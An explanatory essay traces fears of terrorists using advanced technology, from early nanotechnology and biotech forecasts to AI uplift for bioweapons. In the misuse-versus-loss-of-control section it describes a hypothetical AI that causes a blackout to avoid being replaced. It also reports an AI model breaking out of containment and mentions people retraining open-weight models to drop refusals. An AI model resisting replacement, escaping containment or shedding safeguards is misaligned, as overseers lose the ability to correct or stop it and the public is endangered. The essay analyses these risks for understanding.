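# The fear of terrorists with advanced technology, from early forecasts to AI

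## What does the fear of terrorists with advanced technology claim?

Since at least the 1980s, people who write about the future of technology have warned that progress in computing and biology would let a small group, or even one person, kill on a scale that once only a state could. Today the worry is mostly that a terrorist could use an artificial intelligence (AI) system as a tutor or assistant in building a weapon, especially a biological one.

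Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, a column from July 2026, contains a typical statement of the fear. Journalists at the US news outlet had privately asked almost every AI leader they met which risk worried them most. Nearly all named a deadly pathogen, created by a "bad actor" with the help of an advanced model, that spreads too quietly and too fast for anyone to stop. The journalists called this plausible rather than likely. They didn't name the leaders or say how many they had asked, so the column is only decent evidence that the worry is common among people who build AI, and much weaker evidence that it is well founded.

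The same people speak more cautiously in public. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking US lawmakers to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders and customers. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories see "a real possibility" that AI will gradually remove the knowledge barrier that has kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. They also call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and say the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

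### Four claims in one

The fear bundles together four claims, and a person can accept some of them while rejecting others:

1. Technology spreads dangerous abilities to people who did not have them before.
2. Some of those people want to use them to kill.
3. Defences will not be ready in time.
4. The harm could be far greater than anything terrorists have done so far.

The claim about ability gets the most attention. According to Axios, engineering a new pathogen now takes rare expertise, special equipment and years of failed experiments, and AI speeds up all of this. AI tutoring would remove the main obstacle if would-be attackers fail mainly because they do not know what to do, but it would help much less if they lack materials, money or practical skill. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, describes this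 as an open dispute. Some experts hold that the difficulty of getting equipment and regulated materials, and of carrying out complex procedures, would still stop most untrained people.

Writers on the subject tend to take the claim about motive for granted. The "bad actor" in the Axios column has no stated aim. But a group fighting for a territory has an obvious reason not to start an epidemic there, since its own supporters would catch the disease too. Presumably few people would want such a weapon, and whether any of them could make one is a separate question from how well AI teaches. Technology might also affect motives. One scenario by Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, includes persuasive AI that makes it easier to recruit technically skilled people for mass-casualty attacks.

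The claim about defences is that an attack with an engineered disease may come before the defences are ready, not that defence is impossible. For example, according to the open letter, scientists published methods more than two decades ago for rebuilding viruses from strands of DNA. DNA suppliers set up a voluntary scheme for screening orders in 2009, and in 2026 the signatories were still asking Congress to make screening compulsory. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit organisation, signed because in her view advancing tools "continue to outpace safeguards". Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3% had any safeguard, meaning a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. They also cite a study which suggests that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. But AI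 can also help defenders by speeding up the detection of outbreaks and the development of vaccines and drugs.

The claim about scale separates this fear from ordinary concern about terrorism. Unlike a bomb, a contagious disease continues to do damage after the attack as it spreads, and Axios expects that an engineered one would be far harder to contain than COVID-19. Someone who accepts the other claims but doubts this one will expect more frequent attacks of a familiar size, which would be a serious problem for the police and the health services but would not put civilisation at risk.

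### Who counts as a terrorist

No definition of terrorism is generally accepted, as the US National Institute of Justice notes in *Terrorism*. The U.S. Code's *Annual country reports on terrorism*, the section of federal law behind the State Department's yearly survey, defines it as "premeditated, politically motivated violence perpetrated against noncombatant targets by subnational groups or clandestine agents". The FBI's definition also covers unlawful force against property, and requires intent to intimidate or coerce a government or population for political or social ends. Both definitions cover a group that bombs a railway station to push a government out of a war, but arguably neither covers a loner who poisons strangers because he hates humanity, since he has no political aim.

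The fear concerns lone individuals as much as groups, and the broader term *non-state actor* covers both. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* gives the definition the Security Council adopted in its effort to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from such actors. A non-state actor is an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State", which includes both a doomsday cult and a smuggler who sells weapons material purely for profit. Datan (2005) observed in *Security Council Resolution 1540* that putting the resolution into practice does not rely on any definition of "terrorist", so the Council avoided the argument over how to define terrorism.

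States pose a different kind of danger from terrorists. A government already has laboratories, budgets and trained staff, so it needs an AI tutor less than a cult does. An enemy can also threaten its territory and population in return, which gives it a reason for restraint that a hidden group may lack. Ordinary criminals want money, and a ransomware gang, which locks up a victim's files and demands payment, needs victims who are alive and able to pay. Some groups don't fit neatly into any of these types, such as those that a government secretly sponsors. The words "clandestine agents" in the American definition can include some of them.

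Surveys and news reports often group all these attackers together. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. One of these combined cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm by any attacker, so an army's autonomous drones and a cult's pathogen would both raise its rating. Axios cited the result, a 12% chance of catastrophe by 2030 even with reasonable countermeasures, to support the worry about a killer pathogen, although the experts hadn't rated pathogens or terrorists separately. Axios also grouped attackers together by describing its "bad actor" as either state-sponsored or "a well-resourced individual".

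In his study, Martin treats wars between states, totalitarian regimes and the spread of weapons to rogue actors as separate routes to disaster, and he judges war the biggest threat of the three.

### Weapons, skills and models

*Weapons of mass destruction* are nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons. The term classifies weapons by how they work, not by how many people they kill in a given attack. Anthrax spores in an envelope therefore count even if they kill only one person, while a hijacked airliner does not, whatever the death toll.

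Much of the knowledge and equipment behind such weapons is *dual-use*, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Researchers order synthetic DNA online to develop vaccines, for example, but suppliers fear that someone will order it to build a dangerous virus. Banning the trade would block a great deal of legitimate medical work, so the open letter calls for checks on orders and customers instead.

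A *novice* is a person without specialist training in the relevant science, such as an accountant who has never worked in a laboratory. Some of what a novice lacks is in textbooks, but the rest is *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. For example, an experienced technician can tell by looking that a cell culture is about to fail. Tacit knowledge long seemed a natural barrier against misuse because people can't get it by reading. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems can now provide some kinds of it, for instance by diagnosing what went wrong in an experiment.

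*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a harmful task with AI than with the means already available, such as an internet search. If ten of 100 novices complete a laboratory task with a search engine, and 15 of another 100 complete it with a search engine and an AI system, the uplift is five successes per hundred people. A chatbot's alarming answer provides no uplift if the same answer is on the first page of search results. Researchers usually test uplift on harmless stand-in tasks because an experiment with real weapons could break national laws or international treaties. Experts disagree about who gains most. AI might turn novices into capable attackers, or it might mainly save time for people who already have the training, which would increase the number of dangerous people far less.

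Finally, an *open-weight model* is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter because its developer has published its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its answers. One example is R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When a person uses a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude, the request passes through the company's system, and the company can refuse it or close the account. No company has that control when someone runs R1 on their own computer. That person can also retrain the model until it no longer refuses requests, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of open-weight models. If that is right, a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may be available in an open-weight model, without dependable safeguards, some months later.

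### Misuse and loss of control

The fear of terrorists is one of two main fears about advanced AI. It is a fear of *misuse*, in which a person deliberately uses a technology to cause harm. For example, an extremist might get an AI system to help him break into the computers that run a regional power grid. He could then shut the grid down in midwinter, killing hundreds of people.

In another scenario, the same grid fails on the same night and the same number of people die, but no extremist is involved. The electricity company uses an AI system to plan maintenance, and the company's engineers are about to replace the system. To prevent this, it breaks into the grid's computers and causes the blackout, and the engineers cannot get back in. This is *loss of control*, meaning harm by AI systems that people can no longer correct or stop and that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

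The extremist's attack depended on a malicious user, and the system contributed by doing what he wanted. In the engineers' case, the danger would be just as great if nobody were malicious, because the fault lies in what the system pursues. Researchers call this fault *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or users intend. The term can be ambiguous because makers and users may intend different things. The extremist's assistant was aligned with him but badly misaligned with the company that built it.

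Misuse could also lead to loss of control. Bengio and colleagues point out that a person could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, out of malice or in the belief that humans should have less of it. An AI system can also escape its restrictions without causing a disaster. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) mentions news from July 2026 that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. A breakout that people can still end is not loss of control in the full sense.

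The overlap also affects the statistics. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the category "dangerous capabilities" covers harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, so a high score could reflect either fear, or both.

### How bad is "catastrophic"?

Estimates of these dangers usually give a probability of catastrophe, a word with no fixed meaning. Saeri and colleagues called an outcome catastrophic if it involved, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A cyberattack that cost banks $150 billion and killed nobody would count, while an epidemic that killed 900,000 people would, on its deaths alone, fall into the class below, "severe". The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule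 might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

Other forecasts use a much higher threshold. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with those of forecasting tournaments, one of which required 800 million deaths. The tournaments' probabilities for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, while the experts in the newer survey gave weapons and cyberattacks 21%, assuming nobody takes further precautions. The same forecaster could give both answers without contradiction, because a loss of $100 billion is far more likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. The estimates also depend on assumptions about precautions, and the same experts' 21% fell to 12% with practical countermeasures in place.

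Martin uses an even stricter standard, an existential catastrophe, in which humanity irreversibly loses its long-term potential. An engineered epidemic that killed 50 million people but did not destroy civilisation would be many times deadlier than any terrorist attack on record. It would easily pass the threshold of a million deaths but fall well short of 800 million, and it would not be an existential catastrophe by Martin's standard.

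## How did terrorists enter forecasts of technology before modern AI?

People have worried about powerful technology in private hands since at least the start of the nuclear age. In 1940 the physicist R. M. Langer predicted that households would soon get their heat and light from a small supply of uranium, but he saw a problem if the metal reached "eccentrics and criminals", according to *Don't Count Society Out* (Brown and Duguid, 2001). Such people were a minor complication in his forecast, but by the early 2000s they were the main danger in some forecasts about nanotechnology, genetic engineering and computer networks.

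### Nanotechnology and the hacker in a basement

The nanotechnology that first alarmed people meant building things atom by atom with machines too small to see, which the American engineer Eric Drexler called assemblers. Assemblers that could copy themselves would make goods almost free, but if they could also survive in the open, they might multiply like bacteria and destroy the living world.

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) worried most about an attack by a hostile state. The book dates from the Cold War, and much of its strategy concerns how the democracies could stay ahead of the Soviet Union without frightening it into a war. Private attackers come up mainly as a reason why a worldwide ban on nanotechnology and AI would fail. Nuclear weapons need rare metals and large plants that inspectors can find, whereas assemblers would be microscopic and AI software would be intangible.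 Drexler asked how anyone could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" was not close to a breakthrough. Research also had no obvious stopping point, since ordinary biochemistry and computing lead towards nanotechnology and AI in small, profitable steps.

Drexler expected attack to be easier than defence at first, because a dangerous replicator is much simpler to design than a system that can stop it, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He therefore wanted to delay attacks until defences were ready. The leading countries would let the public use assemblers that could make only approved products, and would let researchers experiment inside tiny sealed laboratories that burned their contents if anyone tried to open them. They might also destroy the records of how they had built the first assemblers. Meanwhile they would develop "active shields", automated defences that would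 patrol the environment for dangerous replicators and stop them.

In this plan, terrorists would be fairly easy to defend against once the shields existed. Drexler argued that defenders would have prepared positions, stockpiles and local knowledge, while a hidden group could attack only with what it had gathered in secret. But the plan depends heavily on AI. Drexler hoped that automated engineers, working a million times faster than people, would design the shields, and that AI systems could be made trustworthy enough to check one another. Anyone who doubts that people could control such systems also has reason to doubt that the shields would stop terrorists.

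The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, is more explicit about terrorism. It describes deliberate abuse as a greater danger than accidents, since nobody would have a good commercial reason to build a machine that could survive in the wild. But it does not treat terrorism as an immediate concern, because nerve gas was already fairly easy to make and no terrorist had destroyed a city with it. Governments had carried out the nuclear and chemical attacks on Hiroshima, Nagasaki and Iraqi Kurdistan. The chapter argues that terrorists were unlikely to choose nanotechnology as long as it remained harder than the chemistry of nerve gas.

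That is a good argument about the order in which terrorists would take up weapons, and it doesn't depend on anything specific to nanotechnology. The authors also expected warnings, because causes tend to produce protesters before stone-throwers and letter bombs before car bombs. This part is weaker, because a loner or a closed sect can attack without first escalating in public. Four years later the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. The authors themselves assumed that somebody would eventually build a dangerous replicator, "if only out of sheer spite", and they wanted regulation to delay this until defences were ready.

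### Joy's essay

In April 2000 the fear reached a much larger audience when the magazine *Wired* published Bill Joy's essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy was a co-founder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. The essay compared nuclear, biological and chemical (NBC) weapons with genetics, nanotechnology and robotics (GNR).

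Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, and biological and chemical weapons had tended to require large programmes. Governments had developed all three, mostly for military use. Companies were competing to develop the newer technologies for commercial use, and Joy expected that these would need neither large facilities nor rare materials. Engineered organisms and tiny robots would also be able to copy themselves, so a small attacker would not need a large stock of weapons.

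Joy called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". The phrase depends on the strong assumption that knowledge alone would be enough, and he gave little evidence for it. Even so, his comparison has lasted. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, quoted it in a 2026 essay on the risks of AI.

Joy feared attacks by "extreme individuals" and small groups. His example came from Frank Herbert's novel *The White Plague*, in which a molecular biologist avenges his murdered family by releasing a contagious disease that kills selectively. Joy thought genetic engineering would give people the power to create such a plague in war, by accident or as an act of terrorism. He also suggested, without describing a working example, that nanotechnology could produce weapons that struck only one region or one genetically distinct group. An attacker who could spare his own side would have less reason to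 hold back.

Joy's other fear in the essay was of intelligent machines. In 1998 he had met the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who gave him part of a forthcoming book, *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. The book quoted a passage in which people hand over one decision after another to machines because the machines decide better. The machines do not seize power, but society becomes so complicated and so dependent on them that switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the passage's other scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs everyone else.

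Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, wrote the passage. His bombs had killed three people over 17 years and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him a murderer and criminally insane, but saw some merit in his reasoning. Joy added that we were lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. He therefore used Kaczynski both as a source for an argument about loss of control and as an example of the kind of person who might misuse biology.

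Joy did not clearly rank the two fears, and readers disagreed about which mattered more to him. He traced both to self-replication. A plague could spread uncontrollably whether a terrorist released it or it escaped from a laboratory, and a robot that built improved copies of itself might displace humanity with no terrorist involved.

He proposed *relinquishment*, which meant giving up the development of the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, the pursuit of some knowledge. He rejected Drexler's shields because one strong enough to protect the biosphere might malfunction and attack it, like an immune system turning on the body. He cited the United States as a precedent, since it had abandoned its biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same, partly because such weapons would be easy to copy and might reach terrorists. He wanted international verification,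 a code of conduct for scientists, and whistleblowers to report violations.

The precedent is less encouraging than Joy made it sound. He said that relinquishment would need verification like that for biological weapons, on a much larger scale. But the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspection system, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement that would have created one. The Soviet Union had signed the treaty and then run a huge secret programme in violation of it. Governments had shown that they could renounce a weapon, but not that they could check whether everyone else had done so, and checking private laboratories all over the world would be harder still.

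Joy's predictions have had mixed success. He thought assemblers were quite likely within 20 years, but none had been built by 2020. He also expected that by 2030 manufacturers would make machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. Specialised AI chips of the mid-2020s come close to that, at least for the simple arithmetic AI needs, although they use ordinary silicon rather than the molecular electronics he expected.

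### The replies to Joy

The press took an interest in the Unabomber at once. *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us*, an early report in The Register, a British technology news site, complained that sensationalists had pounced on the Unabomber quotation. It doubted that verification was practical or that a robotic world was possible in its readers' lifetimes, and speculated that a machine might never exceed its inventor's intelligence. By October, Joy was giving talks or publishing articles on the subject at least once a week, according to Dixon (2000) in *Manifest Technology*.

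John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, two researchers who studied how people use technology, made the most thorough case against the essay. They argued that Joy thought the technologies could not be stopped because he had assumed nothing around them would change. Earlier forecasters had made the same mistake. In 1974 nuclear experts predicted some 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but there were about 100. Brown and Duguid's best recent example was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable in the late 1990s until protesters, regulators and shoppers turned against it. One company had earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified maize and was spending hundreds of millions to deal with contamination from the maize.

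This is strong evidence that society can slow down an industry, but it is much weaker evidence about terrorists, who, unlike companies, need neither customers nor a regulator's approval. Brown and Duguid thought Joy worried more about technology getting out of hand than about it falling into malicious hands, and most of their reply addresses the first worry.

Some of their points do apply to an attacker. Colleagues and rivals in closely connected laboratories constantly watch one another's work, which makes a secret project harder to hide and spreads the knowledge needed for countermeasures. Scientific societies, universities and government agencies, rather than lone individuals, developed modern science, and a person who cuts himself off from them loses their help. People can also organise against an epidemic by changing their behaviour and improving sanitation. Brown and Duguid accepted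 that an isolated man like Kaczynski could be a significant threat, though "hardly to society as a whole".

Their argument about robots has held up less well. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from a machine with the language, common sense or learning ability of a five-year-old child. That was a reasonable description of 2001, but modern AI has made it outdated, and they had relied on it to dismiss the fear of machines that displace people. Their preferred remedy, new institutions to match the new technologies, does not depend on that mistake, and neither does their warning that exaggerating threats is itself harmful because it makes civil liberties look like a luxury.

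Kurzweil thought the dangers Joy described were real, and often defended him against people who called them impossible. He believed a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to create a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. But in *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) disagreed with Joy about giving up whole fields, which he argued would make matters worse. A government could not cancel nanotechnology like a single project, because it was the result of miniaturisation in thousands of laboratories with different aims. A ban would deprive the sick of treatments and drive the work underground, where "less stable, less responsible practitioners", such as terrorists, would have a monopoly on deadly expertise. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, another reply to Joy, called relinquishment a "utopian fantasy" because no one could stop every company, government and hidden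 group in the world.

Kurzweil did accept what he called fine-grained relinquishment, in which researchers would give up a few especially dangerous designs, such as machines able to copy themselves in the natural environment, and carry on with the rest. Otherwise he relied on regulation, police surveillance and, above all, defensive technology. His test case was the computer virus. People had once feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but antivirus software, he wrote, had kept the damage to well under 0.1 per cent of the benefits of computing. He gave no source for this figure.

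The obvious objection to Kurzweil's argument is that computer viruses rarely kill anyone. He replied that this strengthened his case, because people release harmless viruses more freely and take less trouble to stop them, whereas a lethal threat would bring a far more intense response. But defences against software viruses work much faster than defences against biological ones. A company can send a software repair to millions of computers in a day, while a new vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to each patient. Kurzweil later recognised part of this difficulty in his evidence to the US Congress, *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. He named biotechnology as the most immediate danger, called for much more work on antiviral drugs, and noted that a bioterrorist does not have to get his inventions past the drug regulator.

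The two men disagree largely about who would obey a ban. Joy has a point if terrorists depend on knowledge and tools from open research, because slowing that research would also slow the terrorists. But if they could make progress without it, a ban would mostly hinder the people developing defences. In 2000 almost no terrorist group did original biology or nanotechnology, which supports Joy on this question but does not make his ban enforceable.

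### After September 11

Until 2001, many specialists doubted that terrorists wanted to kill on a very large scale. Brian Jenkins, an American terrorism researcher, had argued in the 1970s that they wanted a lot of people watching rather than a lot of people dead. The attacks of September 11, which killed almost 3,000 people, made his view much harder to believe. The hijackers used knives and passenger jets, so the attacks were evidence that terrorists wanted mass killing but not that they could use advanced technology. Anthrax letters then killed five Americans that autumn and made a biological attack seem close, so the fear of terrorists who wanted mass killing merged with the fear of biological weapons.

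According to the Kurzweil Library's *Nanotechnology*, an essay by a member of the Foresight Institute, reporters also began to ask how terrorists might abuse nanotechnology, and a large American scientific association invited the institute to a meeting on the war on terrorism. The coverage was calmer than the author had expected. In November, Joy and Kurzweil debated the dangers of new technology at Washington National Cathedral.

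In *Our Final Hour* (2003), the British astrophysicist and Astronomer Royal Martin Rees gave civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century without a severe setback. He covered dangers including climate change, nuclear war and risky physics experiments, but gave special weight to "terror and error" in biotechnology. He often imagined a lone attacker, perhaps with the outlook of someone who writes computer viruses, who might not even mean to cause a disaster.

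Rees's central argument is that if millions of people could each cause a catastrophe, one irrational act or one mistake would be enough, whereas a nuclear war requires a decision by one of a few governments. If a million people had the ability, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of using it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be about 63%. Almost everyone in this example is harmless, so reassurance about the average scientist doesn't help much. But the example assumes that each person could succeed alone, at the first attempt. If only one attempt in a thousand succeeded, the yearly chance of a catastrophe would fall to about 0.1%.

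Rees had little confidence in any remedy. He discussed restraint in some kinds of research, but doubted that any ban could be enforced everywhere. He considered much more intrusive surveillance, which would reduce privacy, and suggested that settlements in space would at least protect humanity from extinction. He was confident enough in the danger to bet that a biological attack or accident would kill a million people by 2020.

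By 2005 Joy and Kurzweil had moved closer together. After scientists published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, the two men wrote an article together for the *New York Times*, which the Foresight Institute's *Kurzweil & Joy protest risky (natural) nanomachine recipe publication* quotes. They asked for international agreements to limit such publications, which was a modest form of Joy's relinquishment. They also asked for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses, which was Kurzweil's remedy on a large scale.

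By then, biology had largely replaced nanotechnology as the weapon terrorists were expected to use. MIT Technology Review's *Rewriting Life* described a growing scientific consensus that terrorists and rogue states could engineer dangerous new pathogens, and cited a report from the US National Academies. Nanotechnology looked less urgent. In 2007 two writers described the field as an adolescent that needed time to grow, in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that ends on a page of *The stealth threat*, an interview with Drexler.

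The claims also became bolder. In 1991 Drexler and his co-authors considered terrorism a distant concern, and in 2000 Joy thought the danger was close. Myhrvold (2013), a former chief technology officer of Microsoft, wrote that a handful of people, perhaps even one, could already kill millions or billions.

### Hackers, cyberterrorists and the electronic Pearl Harbor

Forecasts about computing followed a similar course, and they are easier to check because the technology now exists. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into an American military computer by mistake and starts a game called Global Thermonuclear War. The computer does not distinguish the game from reality. It keeps trying to launch real missiles after the boy stops playing, and its operators cannot stop it.

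The film is closer to a story about loss of control than to one about misuse, because the intruder is not a terrorist and the greater danger comes from the machine. Officials nevertheless drew a lesson about intruders. As the journalist Fred Kaplan recounts in *Dark Territory* (2016), President Reagan saw the film and asked his top general whether someone could really break into the military's computers. A week later, the general reported that the problem was much worse than that. In 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computer systems.

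Terrorists took the teenager's place over the following decade. In 1991 the US National Research Council warned in *Computers at Risk* that a future terrorist might do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb. The same year the security writer Winn Schwartau told Congress to expect an "electronic Pearl Harbor", and senior officials used the phrase repeatedly in the 1990s. They meant a surprise attack through computer networks on electricity, telephones or banks. The comparison made it less clear who would attack, since a state with a large navy had carried out the real attack on Pearl Harbor.

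Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist then at Georgetown University, examined the evidence of cyberterrorism for Congress in May 2000, a month after Joy's essay. She counted an attack as cyberterrorism only if it had a political or social aim and caused violence, or at least enough harm to create fear, and very few attacks qualified. In 1998 Tamil guerrillas had flooded Sri Lankan embassies with about 800 emails a day for two weeks. Intelligence officials described this as the first known terrorist attack on a country's computer systems, but it was a nuisance that hurt nobody.

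Denning also cited a 1999 study from the Naval Postgraduate School, a US military university. It estimated that a terrorist group starting from nothing would take two to four years to mount sophisticated attacks on several systems, and six to ten years to cause mass disruption through coordinated attacks. A group could move faster by hiring outsiders or finding a sponsor. Of the types of group in the study, only religious extremists seemed likely to want the most damaging ability. Denning added that computer attacks are hard to control and lack the drama of a bomb. She thought truck bombs and biological weapons were the greater threat for the time being.

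September 11 did not produce the expected cyberattack either. In 2002 the US Naval War College ran a war game called "Digital Pearl Harbor", in which specialists planned attacks on American infrastructure. They concluded that a serious attack would need $200 million, five years of preparation and a country's intelligence resources. Two years later Gabriel Weimann, a communication researcher at the University of Haifa, published *Cyberterrorism: How Real Is the Threat?* and found no recorded case of real cyberterrorism. He thought the fear had grown because it combined fears of random violence and of computers, and because politicians, the press and a growing security industry had reasons to repeat it. He still took the danger seriously, because a younger generation of terrorists would know more about computers and success against conventional terrorism might push groups towards new methods.

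Attackers have since done much of what the forecasts described, but the most serious attacks have come from states and criminals. Stuxnet, a program widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked equipment at an Iranian nuclear site around 2010. In December 2015, hackers whom the US government links to Russia cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers for several hours. In 2021, a criminal gang's ransomware attack led the operator of a major American fuel pipeline to shut it down for days. Terrorist groups have mostly used the internet for propaganda, recruitment and fundraising.

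The forecasters of the 1990s were right that infrastructure was vulnerable, but terrorists struggled to exploit it, as Denning and Weimann had expected. The timetable in the study that Denning reported assumed that a group would have to train, hire or borrow its experts, so it would shorten if software could supply the same skill.

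## Why might better technology let fewer people do more harm?

The desire to kill thousands of strangers and the skill to do it are rarely found in the same person. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei argues that AI could remove this protection by giving the skill to people who have only the desire.

### Motive and ability

Amodei observes that mass killing takes both a motive and the ability to act on it. A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague. Someone who could release one probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a disciplined temperament and a promising career to lose. Amodei therefore suggests that people with more ability to carry out mass killing may tend to have less motive to do it.

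An AI system could break this pattern if it could guide an average person through the work. The loner would then have the ability of a virologist but not the reasons virologists have for restraint. Amodei imagines help that lasts for weeks or months, rather than a single dangerous answer. The system would explain each stage and work out what went wrong, much as technical support helps someone repair a computer.

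Some attackers have had both the ability and the desire to kill. Kaczynski was a gifted mathematician, and the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a US biodefence researcher, had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. There is also evidence that many terrorists are fairly well educated. Amodei replies that we should expect this if attacks are difficult, because only the more capable attackers succeed. That is a fair point, but it means we can't use a list of successful attackers to determine whether ability and the desire to kill are negatively correlated. Researchers would also need to know about the people who wanted to attack but never managed to, and most of them leave no record.

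Holden Karnofsky had made much the same argument 16 months earlier, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). He observed that few people have the expertise to make a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer have the expertise and want to use it. He cited an estimate, from testimony to the US Congress, that about 30,000 people could assemble any influenza virus whose genome is public. That is roughly one person in 270,000 worldwide, and he noted that others might put the number lower. A capable enough AI system would in effect give every user an expert adviser.

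Karnofsky's version assumes that expert advice would help novices substantially, which researchers can test without any AI. They could ask experts, such as virologists, to advise novices by text message on a harmless task of similar difficulty. If the novices still failed, an AI system that only matched those experts wouldn't help them much either.

The argument fits into a short formula:

**expected capable attackers = people with the motive × share of them with the ability**

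Suppose that 10,000 people in the world want to start a deadly epidemic and that 1 in 100,000 of them is able to. Both numbers are invented. Multiplying them gives 0.1 capable attackers, so there is probably no one who is both willing and able. If AI raised the share to 1 in 100, there would be 100 capable attackers, even though no more people wanted to start an epidemic than before.

The formula uses the share among people with the motive, which may differ from the share in the whole population. If Amodei is right about the negative correlation, the share among people with the motive is lower today than estimates like Karnofsky's suggest, and AI could raise it by more.

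### Amodei's answers to objections

When Anthropic began discussing biological risks in 2023, sceptics replied that everything a chatbot could tell an attacker was already on Google. Amodei says this was never true, because certain key steps and a lot of practical know-how cannot be found there. Sceptics then objected that the models offered theory and could not help with the whole process. In reply, he cites Anthropic's own tests from mid-2025, which suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in some relevant areas.

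Another objection is that society can stop attackers in ways that don't involve AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA. Amodei supports mandatory screening, and cited an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the genetic sequence of a dangerous historical virus. He thinks screening should supplement safeguards on AI models, not replace them.

He thinks the best objection, which he has rarely heard, is that people might be able to carry out such an attack and still not do it. An epidemic could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular victims, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. The work would also take months, and most disturbed individuals may not have the patience.

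Amodei calls this "very flimsy protection". Motives can change, and ideological terrorists such as the September 11 hijackers have shown plenty of patience. He adds that murderers seem to follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s and mass shootings became more common later, although no new technology explains the change. If he is right, a method could go unused for years and then spread quickly after one famous attack, so long periods without an attack would be weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

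The rarity of the motive doesn't reassure Amodei either, since it would have to lead to an attack only once. One attack could indeed do great harm, but this reasoning is hard to test because a believer can attribute any number of years without an attack to luck. Amodei does offer a rough forecast. He thinks an attack is unlikely to come as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he sees a serious risk of a major one once millions of people have had the ability for a few years.

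### An attack is a chain of steps

The strongest argument against Amodei is that an attack takes several abilities, and a person may have some but not others. An attacker has to choose a weapon, plan the work, get the materials, make the weapon and avoid discovery until the end. If each of these five steps had an independent 50% chance of success, the whole attack would succeed about 3% of the time. An AI system that made one step certain to succeed would raise that to only about 6%.

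The political scientist John Mueller used this reasoning against the fear of nuclear terrorism in *The Atomic Terrorist* (2008). A group would have to obtain highly enriched uranium, recruit specialised scientists and keep everything secret for a long time, and he judged its chance of doing all this to be vanishingly small. According to a University of Ottawa paper by Kwok, Mueller drew on Michael Levi, who described 20 steps, each of which had to succeed for the plot to continue.

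A plot's chance of success depends heavily on the odds at each step. A plot with 20 steps has about a one-in-a-million chance if each step has a 50% chance of success, but a 12% chance if each step has a 90% chance. An analyst can also make any plot look hopeless by dividing it into more steps without raising the odds of each one.

The calculation also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the others. Suppose half of all groups are competent and pass each of five steps 80% of the time, while the other half pass each step only 20% of the time. The average success rate at each step is still 50%, but about 16% of groups now complete all five, because the same competent groups keep succeeding. Attackers can also try again if a failure doesn't expose them. With two attempts at each step, the original 3% chance of completing all five rises to 24%. A group can repeat a failed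 experiment in a private laboratory, but it usually can't try again after approaching an undercover police officer.

Finally, the claim that AI would only double the chance of success comes from assuming that the step it makes certain had a 50% chance before. Making a step certain divides the overall chance by that step's old probability, so it helps far more when the step was hard. Five steps at 10% each give a chance of 1 in 100,000, the same as the invented share in the formula above. If AI made one of them certain, the chance would rise to 1 in 10,000, and if it made three certain, to 1 in 100, which is the other invented share.

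The chain therefore makes the argument about motive and ability more specific without refuting it. The argument now depends on whether AI can ease several of the hard steps.

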